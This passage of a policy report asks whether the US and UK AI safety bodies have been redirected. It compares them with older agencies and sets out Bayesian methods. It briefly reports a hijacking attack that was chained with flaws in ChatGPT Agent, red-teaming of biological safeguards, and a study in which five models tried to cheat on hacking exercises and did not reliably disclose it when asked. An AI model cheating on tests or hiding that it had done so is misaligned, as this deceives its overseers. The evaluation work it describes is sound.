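Counting items on a body's news page is the easiest way to estimate these shares, but it can be badly wrong. If a body completed four evaluations in a year at 1,500 staff hours each, and issued 36 promotional press notices at 10 hours each, promotion would make up 90 percent of the items but only about 6 percent of the hours (360 of 6,360).

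To weight by time, the coder multiplies each project's hours by the fraction that belongs in a category, adds up the results and divides by total hours. Internal project records are the best source for hours. Without them, an outsider can roughly estimate hours from the number of people on each team, or assign each type of product a plausible range of hours and check whether the conclusion holds at both the low and high ends.

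Staff hours do not measure influence, since Lutnick's few sentences about DeepSeek probably reached far more people than the benchmark results did. But influence is separate from what the staff are there to do, and a body whose press office exaggerates good research has a different problem from one that has stopped doing research.

### How the center tested other Chinese models

The four later assessments differ considerably in how much they cover danger. To assess Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, staff ran eight capability benchmarks, two of them on hacking. NIST reported that the model was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Its answers matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and 7 percent in English. In its first month, users downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1.

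The next assessment is the closest to a comparison of industrial strength. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, the center borrowed a method from exam scoring that treats models as students and tasks as questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. The center estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

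The score gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only the hacking tests directly measure a dangerous ability, and they make up a fifth of the score. The published assessment includes no tests of safeguards, agent hijacking or censorship. Someone classifying this work could reasonably count much of it as competition analysis, which the 2025 mission statement added.

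Yet the same assessment has the clearest sign of independence. The center committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand, then reported that DeepSeek's model was generally cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model that met its criteria for a fair price comparison. DeepSeek's costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher, depending on the benchmark. An office that existed to promote American AI would have had little reason to publish this result.

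The two July 2026 assessments concentrated on misuse. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. CAISI found that publicly available hijacking attacks never worked against the model, a result that favors the Chinese developer. The GLM-5.2 report still includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

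In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the US and UK testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. NIST reported that Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. These tests clearly count as evaluation.

### Security testing of American products

The center also tests American models, but outsiders usually learn the details from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the center's staff found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The staff first thought OpenAI's defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the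 agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Over the same period, the UK institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it versions of its models without some guardrails and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors users. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained parts of its monitoring system in response.

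Both projects could be coded as evaluation or as services to industry. The companies used the findings first, which suggests services. But testing safeguards was one of the four evaluation areas in the British founding paper, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. Without records of the hours spent, it is fairest to code the work as half evaluation and half services for both bodies.

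The American announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), has a narrower emphasis. It presents the center's task as protecting the private sector from security risks and refers readers to the companies' blogs for the findings. This wording supports coding the work as "services", but the testers would have done much the same work under the 2024 agreements.

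### The coded record of both bodies

The table sorts the known activities of both bodies into the periods before and after the US center's renaming on June 3, 2025.

| Category | US center, before | US center, after | UK institute, before | UK institute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Five published assessments of Chinese models; private tests of American ones | Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Tests of GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 |
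| Safety research | Article on AI agents | Articles on cheating, measurement and attack competitions | Work on testing methods | Study of cheating in tests |
| Standards and guidance | Two drafts on misuse | Documents on statistics, monitoring, incident response and uplift; agent standards | Paper on its approach to evaluations | Technical guidance, October 2026 |
| Services to industry | Planned feedback to developers | Part of the work on ChatGPT Agent | Part of the work on OpenAI's safeguards, from May 2025 | The same work, through the release of GPT-5 |
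| Promotion | None found | Task of opposing foreign regulation, with no published product | None found | None found |

A coder can calculate a rough index for the US center by counting only assessments, guidance documents and research articles. Before the renaming there were two assessments, two guidance drafts and one article, or 40, 40 and 20 percent of the total. Since then there have been five assessments, four guidance documents and the four articles on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, or about 38, 31 and 31 percent. The index is about 11 points, and all of the shift is between functions that the founders wanted.

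That number is weak evidence, because one more research article in the earlier period would have cut it to about 5. It also leaves out most of the center's evaluations. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the center's more than 40 evaluations included tests of unreleased models. The center gave no dates for them, so a researcher can't divide them between the two periods.

Recruitment pages give partial evidence of how much work goes to promotion. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* said the center had received 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan and gave 16 examples of current work. Most concerned security, dangerous capabilities or methods of measurement. None involved opposing foreign regulation, the center's promotional task. This suggests, as does the center's later list of teams, that the task took up little of the technical staff's time. But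 the page was meant to recruit scientists and engineers, and the Commerce Department could assign the diplomatic work to other people.

An index for the UK institute would be guesswork because its products appear in so many forms and places. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in areas critical to national security and public safety, so evaluation was clearly central both before and after June 2025. An index also would not show the removal of bias from the institute's remit. Detecting that change requires the separate risk codes for publications.

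### Whose models, and whose embarrassment

A body that does only evaluation can still promote domestic products if it looks for faults only in foreign ones. To detect this, reviewers can record whose model each report covers and whether any main finding is unwelcome to the government or domestic companies.

All five of the US center's assessments since the renaming cover Chinese models, but two have main findings that someone promoting American AI would have preferred to leave out. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower cost, and the other is that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, ahead of any American one.

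Unwelcome findings about American models are harder to find, although the GLM-5.2 report has some in its appendix. In the Chrome hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with its system-level safeguards off, completed 57.2 percent of the possible steps and GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 percent, so the American model was the more dangerous by that measure. The Kimi K3 assessment six days later did not name the leading American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported only that they averaged 76.2 percent, against 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. The testers may have withheld the names for security reasons or because of their agreements with the companies, but without them readers could not tell which company had built the most capable hacking model.

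The UK institute publishes such findings and names the models. It reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 percent of its hardest hacking tasks and completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. In July 2026 it tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would cheat on hacking exercises, and all five tried to. CyberScoop reported that the models' responses did not reliably disclose the cheating when testers asked about it. The institute depends on both companies for voluntary access, so publishing these results put that access at some risk.

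OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so criticizing them is politically easier for a British minister than for a US commerce secretary. A closer British equivalent would be a critical report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, or a finding that undermined the British government's own plans to adopt AI.

The US center has published assessments only of Chinese models. This is somewhat more likely if officials have converted the center, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5, though companies' confidentiality terms could also explain it. The center has also published findings that favor Chinese developers, which is less likely after conversion, with a ratio of perhaps 0.7. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1, so the visible mix of work barely changes the odds of conversion.

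### Work that outsiders cannot see

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mission as leading "unclassified" evaluations and helping other agencies with theirs. Classified tests may leave no public trace. The center also writes briefings and memos for officials, and the halt in publication has probably added to the work that stays inside government. Evaluations that managers cancel or never approve are invisible too, although a pattern of canceled tests could be strong evidence of conversion.

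Promotion may be even harder to see than secret testing. Officials oppose foreign regulations in meetings and private messages with other governments, and if they succeed, a proposed rule may never appear. The lack of promotional products in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. At the UK institute, the main work hidden from public view is advice to ministers and tests whose results go only to the developer.

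A simple calculation shows how much the missing hours matter. If an outsider can account for a fraction *v* of all staff time, and promotion takes up a share *p* of that visible time, the limits are:

lowest possible promotion share = v × p

highest possible promotion share = v × p + (1 − v)

Suppose the visible work covers 60 percent of staff time and 5 percent of that work is promotion. Promotion's true share of all staff time could then be anywhere from 3 to 43 percent. Better coding of published reports would hardly narrow that range, because almost all of it comes from hours that outsiders cannot see. A legislature could narrow it by asking each body for quarterly staff hours in the five categories, with classified work included in the totals. These figures would fit on one page and would not reveal any test results.

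## What the same signals showed in older agencies

The two AI bodies are too young for anyone to know how they will turn out, but the histories of older agencies give some idea of which signals change first and which change late or never. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and Britain's patient-safety reporting system all kept their names and most of their legal basis while people redirected them or tried to.

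### Outside partners at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and develop a poor region of the South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, a policy they called "grass roots" administration. Under this policy, they handed much of the agricultural program to state colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the more prosperous farmers.

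Philip Selznick called this "co-optation", in which an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to avoid their opposition, and the outsiders then influence what it does. By Selznick's account, the TVA's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency, worked against other New Deal farm programs, and helped shrink the strip of public land around the reservoirs.

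The TVA's choice of partners changed almost at the start. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* reports that one of the first three directors was reluctant to support programs that would help tenant farmers and Black farmers but anger large landowners. A researcher who used the TVA's early practice as the baseline would have found little change afterward, because the departure is visible only in comparison with the founding promises.

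Selznick worked from documents and interviews, so there is no figure for how far the TVA's farm program shifted. Nobody reversed the change in a single step, but the program later became less important as electricity came to dominate the TVA's work.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981 to 1983

At the EPA, almost every signal changed within two years. President Reagan wanted to relieve industry of the cost of environmental rules, and in 1981 he appointed Anne Gorsuch, a telephone company lawyer and former Colorado legislator, to run the agency. *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (Golden 2000) says the administration deliberately worked through appointments, budgets and management instead of new laws. *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon et al. 2017) adds that Gorsuch did try to weaken the Clean Air Act, but that the effort stalled after a draft leaked in June 1981. In both accounts,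 the agency's main statutes stayed in force.

| When | Signal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1981 | Budget | An acting administrator accepted a cut of about $1 billion, 97 percent of it from sewage treatment grants |
| May 1981 | Leadership | Gorsuch took office |
| Within about six weeks | Structure | Gorsuch broke up the Office of Enforcement, the first of three reorganizations in a year |
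| Gorsuch's first year | Output | Regional offices sent 79 percent fewer new civil cases to headquarters, and the EPA sent 69 percent fewer to the Justice Department |
| Fiscal 1980 to 1983 | Budget | The total fell by 21 percent, or 35.5 percent after inflation |
| Under Gorsuch | Staff | The workforce shrank by 26 percent |
| March 1983 | Reversal | Gorsuch resigned under pressure from Congress |

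The earliest budget cut was the least informative because it left most of the EPA's operating budget intact. By Golden's figures, that budget, which pays for work such as research and enforcement, fell 23 percent, from $1.35 billion in 1981 to $1.04 billion in 1983. Staff figures vary more. An article on the website of the radio station AM 590 The Answer reports that Reagan sought a 17.3 percent staff cut and that Congress limited it to 10 percent.

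The fall in cases has more than one possible cause. Gorsuch's reorganizations separated enforcement lawyers from the engineers and scientists they worked with, and moved some staff three times. One former official told Golden that the agency lost at least six months of work to the confusion. Golden could not establish whether Gorsuch meant to slow enforcement, centralize decisions or make the agency more efficient, or whether the appointees were incompetent. There is also evidence that case selection changed. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) reviewed 43 enforcement cases that the EPA had referred to the Justice Department and then withdrawn. The EPA gave streamlining as its reason for reassessing them.

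Golden's interviews with 21 senior career officials show that staff departures can be an unreliable signal. Departures were concentrated in enforcement, as the specialist loss ratio would predict, but the people who left seldom gave policy as the reason. They cited transfers, repeated moves and bosses who graded their presentations in a secret "green book". Some left only in the mid-1980s, blaming burnout from the Gorsuch years, so part of the signal came after the policy had ended. Most senior officials stayed and cooperated, so a researcher waiting for resignations in protest would have missed the change. One official carried out an order to abolish the noise pollution office even though he thought the decision had "tragic consequences".

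Access to decisions was a better clue. Career staff were shut out of meetings, and one told Golden that the only real exchange about the agency's work was between Gorsuch and industry. When William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, returned to replace Gorsuch, he promised in a memo that his staff would keep public records of their calls, letters and schedules.

Ruckelshaus also revived enforcement, but the reversal was incomplete. The White House budget office continued to review and delay the agency's rules, and its opposition helped defeat his plan to limit emissions that cause acid rain. Golden notes that analysts still disagree about how much of the budget Ruckelshaus recovered.

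### Interrupted time-series analysis

A before-and-after comparison like the 79 percent figure can't show whether output was already falling, or whether it fell in the month when a new leader arrived. Interrupted time-series analysis can help with both. It uses regular measurements of an output, such as monthly fines, to estimate the level and trend before a dated event, then tests whether either one changed afterward:

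output = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the event + error

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the event. The term "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so *c* is the immediate rise or fall. The last coefficient, *d*, is the change in the trend.

Suppose an office issues 100 fines in its first month, and the monthly number then rises by two each month. Two years later a new director arrives, and fines drop to 120 a month and stay there. The average before the change was 123 a month, so comparing the averages shows a fall of only about 2 percent. But if the old trend had continued, the office would have issued 148 fines in the director's first month, 28 more than it did. A year after that it would have issued 172, or 52 more than it did.

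The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. It also has to account for the similarity between neighboring months, because treating them as independent makes chance movements look significant. Political scientists often use models by George Box and George Tiao, which estimate this dependence along with the event's effect.

Waterman and Wood apply such a model to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed trucking companies, in *What Do We Do with Applied Research?* A July 1980 law made it much easier to enter the business, and new operating certificates rose from about 1,000 a month to between 2,000 and 6,000. In June 1981 Reagan appointed a new chairman, Reese Taylor, whom the truckers' union was said to favor. Certificates fell by 28 percent the next month and eventually settled 66 percent below the level the law had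 produced.

The larger figure comes from two estimates. The first, −0.26, is the initial effect on the logarithm of monthly certificates. The second, 0.76, is the share of each month's effect that carries over into the next:

final effect = −0.26 / (1 − 0.76) = −1.08

Converting back from logarithms, e^−1.08 is about 0.34, which leaves 34 percent of the earlier level.

Taylor's defenders attributed the fall to a saturated market. Waterman and Wood reply that saturation should have produced a gradual decline starting some time after the law, whereas the fall was abrupt and began with the appointment. They also considered and ruled out budget cuts and an economic shock. The timing is strong evidence, but less conclusive than they suggest, because a rush of applicants after deregulation might also have run out after about a year.

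This trucking case closely fits the textbook definition of conversion. The 1980 law still required applicants to show that they were fit and that the public needed their service. Under President Carter, the commission read those clauses loosely. Taylor defended the clauses before Congress and transferred or removed officials who had favored deregulation. The commission then issued far fewer certificates, although the text of the law had not changed.

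### Clean-air enforcement month by month

Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, used Box-Tiao models to test how far Reagan controlled the EPA's air pollution work between 1977 and 1985. Wood found that elected leaders have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and a zeal for using them. Such an agency can even move its output in the opposite direction from what its political superiors want.

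Anonymous student notes on the article, Wikisum's *Wood*, give the sequence, though their compiler warns against relying on them. Wood had two monthly series, one for monitoring and one for action against violators, and three dated events:

- Reagan took office in January 1981 and began replacing the agency's leaders. Enforcement jumped immediately, apparently because staff expected cuts and wanted to act first, and it stayed high for several months.
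- The fiscal 1982 budget took effect in October 1981 with large cuts that Congress had approved. Enforcement then fell.
- Gorsuch resigned in March 1983. Enforcement returned at once to its 1980 level and continued to rise.

When Wood converted the monthly figures to annual ones, the early resistance no longer showed and the EPA looked obedient to the president. This matters for the AI bodies because most of their figures are annual or irregular.

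Wood's results seem to conflict with the 79 percent fall in regional cases during Gorsuch's first year. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since more than half of that year came after the new budget took effect. The measures also differ, because Wood counted clean-air activity and the regional figure covers new civil cases that needed support from headquarters. Staff who expected headquarters to reject a case had little reason to send it.

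### Which tools of control mattered most

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, extended the approach to seven federal agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They examined whether each agency's output changed in response to five tools of political control: appointments, budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganizations. All seven agencies responded to political control, and appointments were the most important tool.

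The EPA's clean-air work doesn't fit this ranking well, because it changed with the budget and not with the first appointments. The two studies can be reconciled if a new leader is usually enough to change an agency's work, but staff with money, legal powers and a strong sense of mission can resist until they lose the money. Congress and the president also both supported the 1982 budget, so staff could no longer hope that one would protect them from the other.

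Appointing more loyalists doesn't always bring more control. Lewis (2011) cites the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had two to three times as many political appointees as other agencies of its size, as one of several cases that raise doubts about the usual assumption that it does. Researchers have also learned little since Wood and Waterman about when control works. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control* attributes this slow progress to the lack of large datasets on factors such as an agency's expertise and outside support.

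### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new wording

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) shows how quickly an agency's wording can change after its leader does. The bureau opened in 2011 to protect people from abusive lenders and other financial firms. By the time its first director left, it had won nearly $12 billion in relief for more than 25 million consumers, according to the Joint Economic Committee. In November 2017, Trump made his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, the bureau's acting director.

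The new mission statement first appeared at the end of a press release on December 21, about a month later, as Money's *Washington's New Consumer Cop Is Gutting His Own Agency* reported. A law professor's tweet brought it to wider attention, according to USW's *Under Trump, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau isn’t even pretending to protect*. The two versions in insideARM's *Mulvaney Updates CFPB Mission* differ in the first task they list and in their wording on enforcement:

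| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First task listed | Making rules more effective | Identifying and addressing "outdated, unnecessary, or unduly burdensome regulations" |
| Enforcement | "Consistently and fairly" enforcing the bureau's rules | "Consistently" enforcing federal consumer financial law |

The first task in Mulvaney's new mission statement uses almost the same phrase as one of the five objectives that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set for the bureau when it created it. It is therefore more accurate to code the task as "moved up", using the statute as the baseline, than as "added", using the old mission statement. When a statute has several objectives, a new leader can change the agency's purpose by changing their order.

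Other signals soon followed. In a memo on January 23, 2018, Mulvaney told staff that the bureau would no longer "push the envelope" and would rely less on individual enforcement actions, according to JD Supra. *Consumer Protection Agency's New Mission Under Trump* (Common Dreams, 2018) reported that the strategic plan the bureau published in February dropped its former first goal, preventing financial harm to consumers. Mulvaney described the plan in a CFPB press release as a commitment to meet the bureau's statutory responsibilities "but go no further". The White House proposed capping the bureau's budget at $485 million, 23 percent below the $630 million projected for 2018, according to The MReport.

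The bureau also changed whom it consulted. A critical report on the Senate Banking Committee's website says that the first request for information in the bureau's new review explicitly asked industry for its views and did not ask consumers or their advocates.

In April 2018 Mulvaney told bankers that the bureau had ended "regulation by enforcement", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mulvaney Outlines Goals for CFPB Mission Rooted in Statute* (2018). Public enforcement actions fell sharply that year, then recovered by 2020 under another Trump appointee. The count can fall quickly because a director can refuse to approve cases that are ready to file, but it takes longer to recover because staff have to investigate new cases. It is therefore a better early signal of a halt in enforcement than of a recovery.

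Because Mulvaney announced nearly all of this, much of it looks like what Jacob Hacker calls open revision. The wording was an accurate early warning, but anyone who had read Mulvaney's speeches hardly needed it.

### Patient-safety reports with a new use

Britain's National Patient Safety Agency is the closest of these cases to an AI safety body. It was advisory, it worked mainly with information, and it was young when its direction changed. The Department of Health estimated that one in ten patients admitted to hospital suffered unintended harm, and that hospitals could have avoided about half of these incidents by learning from earlier ones (National Audit Office, 2005). The agency built the National Reporting and Learning System to collect reports of such incidents, warn hospitals about dangers and design safer ways of working. It tried to persuade staff that they could report mistakes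 without being blamed.

Dodds and Kodate (2012), in *Understanding institutional conversion*, argue that the system changed from a tool for learning into one for judging. Its information was at first "formative", intended to help staff improve care, and later became "summative", used to measure performance and support decisions about allocating resources. They attribute the change partly to the shifting power of outside groups, but find that leadership and instability inside the organization also mattered.

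Headlines they cite give a rough order of events. By September 2006 a health service journal was calling the agency "at risk", and in January 2007 England's chief medical officer announced a "refocus". The government reviewed the agency's future in 2010 and later closed it, but the reporting system survived. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) describes government regulators using the system's data to assess hospital safety, so the new use had persisted.

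Counting reports would have been misleading, because the reporting system looked healthier each year by volume while its purpose was changing. The useful signal was who used the reports and for what. All hospital trusts were connected to the system by the end of 2004, but at least 35 had sent it no data by August 2005. By March 2009 it had received 3,290,848 reports from England, and 94 percent of health service organizations had reported in the latest quarter, according to the National Patient Safety Agency's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009).

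The legal basis changed somewhat. *Patient-safety-related hospital deaths in England* (Donaldson, Panesar and Darzi, 2014) studied deaths that hospitals reported after reporting such incidents had become mandatory. That change makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones, because a rise might reflect the new obligation rather than more harm or more openness.

### Early and late signals

The four cases suggest a rough order, though it depends on whether leaders were redirecting the agency openly.

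| Agency | Early signals | Later signals | Signals that did not reveal the change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | Partners running the farm program | Land policy; conflict with other farm agencies | Stated purpose, total funding | No clear reversal |
| EPA | Leadership, budget plans, breakup of the enforcement office | Enforcement, departures | Main statutes | Partial, from March 1983 |
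| CFPB | Leadership, then wording | Strategic plan, enforcement | Statute | Enforcement recovered by 2020 |
| Patient-safety system | Outside criticism, then a "refocus" | Regulators' use of the data | Number of reports | Regulators were still using the data in 2015 |

At the EPA and the CFPB, leadership changed first and measurable work changed within months. But new presidents replace the leaders of most agencies, so an appointment is an early but weak sign of mission conversion. The evidence is stronger if the new leader soon breaks up or bypasses the unit that does the agency's core work, as Gorsuch did within weeks at the EPA.

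At the TVA and in the patient-safety system, the change was less obvious, and the best evidence of it was who helped run the program and who used its results. These two cases are closer to conversion in the strict sense, and neither total funding nor the volume of work would have revealed the change. The coding sheet for the AI bodies already records the audience for each evaluation. These cases are a reason to also record what that audience does with the evaluation, even when the number of evaluations looks normal.

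### Similar signals without conversion

All four agencies are in this comparison because something happened to them, so they can't show how often the same signals appear at agencies that nobody redirected. Wood and Waterman's sample has a similar weakness because it comes from a period of unusually strong political pressure.

A researcher who relied on the size of budget cuts could hardly have distinguished Gorsuch's EPA from President Obama's. The agency's operating budget fell by 27 percent between 1980 and 1983, and its budget fell by 23 percent between 2010 and 2013, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Enforcement Budget Even Lower Than Under Trump, Group Says* reported that the agency's main enforcement budget fell to its lowest inflation-adjusted level in 11 years in fiscal 2022, while its leaders were promising tougher enforcement.

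An agency's enforcement can also decline for years without anyone converting its mission. Shimshack and Ward (2005) report that the EPA's civil enforcement fell by more than a third over a decade. Workplace safety inspections fell by more than half between their mid-1980s peak and 2000, and the number of tax levies fell by about 80 percent between 1992 and 2002. The drop in levies was about as large as the fall in regional cases under Gorsuch, but it took ten years instead of one. The speed of a decline, and its timing relative to a decision with a known date, are therefore better indicators of conversion than its size.

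A better test would code the same signals in a random sample of agencies after each change of government, including agencies where little changed. Until someone does this, the historical cases can inform the likelihood ratios for the AI bodies but can't confirm them, so those ratios remain judgments.

### Small bodies with little to count

The EPA had about 10,000 employees under Reagan and produced enough cases to analyze month by month. The AI bodies are far smaller and mostly give advice. Their youth is less of an obstacle to the comparison. The EPA was ten years old when Gorsuch arrived, the CFPB was six when Mulvaney did, and the patient-safety system had been connected to every trust for only two years when its "refocus" began.

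A small body without enforcement powers has fewer ways to resist a new leader, so its work could change almost immediately, without the delay that Wood found at the EPA. It also produces too few outputs for most statistical tests. Suppose a researcher compares equally long periods before and after an event, treating outputs as independent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent fall at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the researcher needs about 46 outputs in the first period. For a 79 percent fall, about 14 are enough.

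The US center published five model assessments in the 13.7 months after its 2025 renaming. At that rate, it would take more than ten years to produce 46 assessments and about three years to produce 14, and a researcher would have to wait equally long after the event. Completed evaluations are a more promising measure, because the center had finished more than 40 by May 2026. With a dated list of them, a researcher could detect a collapse on the scale of the EPA's in well under a year, even if the center published none of the results.

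Waterman and Wood proposed a source for such lists in 1992. They wanted Congress to set up a nonpartisan office to collect output data from every federal agency, monthly where possible, and publish its analysis at least once a year. They acknowledged that some outputs don't suit time-series methods and that counts can be misleading. A testing body that knew Congress was counting could split one evaluation into three, so the office would also need to know what each evaluation covered.

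## Reading the signals together: the US center and the UK institute

The AI bodies have produced so few outputs that a researcher has to judge them from several weak signals of different kinds. Political scientists do this with process tracing, a method for testing rival explanations of a single case by looking for the evidence expected if each were true.

### Evidence a hypothesis must pass and evidence that nearly proves it

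Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence with two questions: must the hypothesis pass this test to survive, and would passing come close to proving it? The answers give four tests:

- A hypothesis has to pass a **hoop test**. Failing eliminates it, but passing proves little.
- A **smoking gun** nearly proves the hypothesis, but its absence only slightly weakens it, because few murderers stay to be seen with the weapon.
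- A **straw in the wind** makes the hypothesis a little more or less plausible.
- A **doubly decisive** test proves one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Single tests this strong are rare.

No evidence is completely conclusive, so the tests differ in degree. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, gives numbers for a smoking-gun test, starting from a hypothesis that is 40 percent likely. The other rows in this table use invented numbers with the same starting point.

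| Test | Chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 50% | 40% | 45% | 36% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 51% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 73% | 36% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 93% | 3% |

Of the six families of signals, only the mix of work provides a hoop test. It would rule out conversion if staff still spent their time looking for dangers and officials still used the results for that purpose. But the records that would show this are not public.

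The other five families mostly supply straws in the wind, including new names, budget totals, departure rates, membership lists and gaps in publication. Collier puts the dog's silence in the Sherlock Holmes story in the same category, because it suggests that the dog knew the intruder but doesn't prove who the intruder was.

These families could still contain conclusive evidence of mission conversion, such as budget text that moves money from testing to promotion, an order to replace evaluators with trade specialists, or a contract that commits a testing body to helping a company sell its models.

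The same clue can count as a different test depending on what the researcher assumes. Collier treats the victim's odd surgical knife in the Holmes story as a smoking gun if such knives are extremely unusual, and as a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual. Similarly, the US center's task of opposing foreign regulation is strong evidence of conversion if the Commerce Department would give a testing body that task only after changing its purpose, and weak evidence if the department gives such tasks to many of its offices. A researcher could find out by checking the mission statements of the department's other offices.

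*Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) argues that the four categories are unnecessary because the strength of evidence is always a matter of degree. That strength can indeed be calculated without the categories, but they still help a researcher decide which documents to ask for.

### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is the easiest to use with several signals:

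odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 3 that an imaginary testing body has undergone conversion, and then learns four things. The ratio for each is a likelihood ratio, and odds convert to a probability with odds ÷ (1 + odds). All numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of conversion | Probability |
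|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| The body gets a new name | 1.2 | 0.40 | 29% |
| A minister's office starts to approve its reports | 1.5 | 0.60 | 38% |
| An order moves half the evaluators to an export team | 3 | 1.80 | 64% |
| The number of published evaluations halves | 2 | 3.60 | 78% |

The last step is a mistake if the order caused the fall in publications. A body that loses half its evaluators will publish about half as many evaluations whatever its purpose, so the fall adds no evidence once the order has been counted. The ratio for the fall is then 1 instead of 2, and the answer is 64 percent.

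In Bennett's terms, evidence that follows entirely from other evidence cannot change a belief any further. Fairfield and Charman therefore judge each ratio by assuming that all the evidence already counted is true. Evidence can also depend only partly on other evidence. If publications had fallen by 90 percent after half the evaluators left, the departures would explain only some of the fall, and the rest would still need explaining.

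Independent weak signals add up, but it takes many of them to make a strong case. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as the standard for decisive evidence. The four ratios in the example multiply to 10.8, or about 10 decibels. Fairfield and Charman also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel, a ratio of about 1.26, is the smallest difference people can reliably judge, so a ratio of 1.2 is hard to tell apart from no evidence.

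### Comparing conversion with particular rivals

The ratios so far compare conversion with "no conversion", which covers many different situations. Fairfield and Charman recommend naming the rival explanations and comparing them one at a time. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

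The reported halt in the US center's publications is an example. The earlier ratio of about 1.3 assumed that officials who had converted the center would halt its reports 60 percent of the time. Officials whose main aim was secrecy would do so almost always, perhaps 95 percent of the time. The ratio for conversion against secrecy is therefore 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, so the halt favors secrecy over conversion, though it is consistent with both.

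Four explanations need comparing: conversion, narrowing within the original mission, layering by security agencies, and politically directed secrecy. More than one can be true, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum to the article, so the comparison should identify which explains most of the change.

Much of the evidence about the center also comes from unnamed sources. Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence in such cases as the fact that a source said X, and ask how likely the source would be to say it under each explanation. Reuters reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems for the planned staff move. The official would probably have given that reason whatever the real motive was, so the statement barely changes the odds. The former officials who described the informal reporting line to the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, were not defending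 their own decision, although they may dislike the current leadership. The two reports probably describe the same arrangement, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### The signals side by side

In this table, a ratio above 1 favors conversion and a ratio below 1 counts against it. All the ratios are judgments.

| Signal | Body | Direction | Best rival explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
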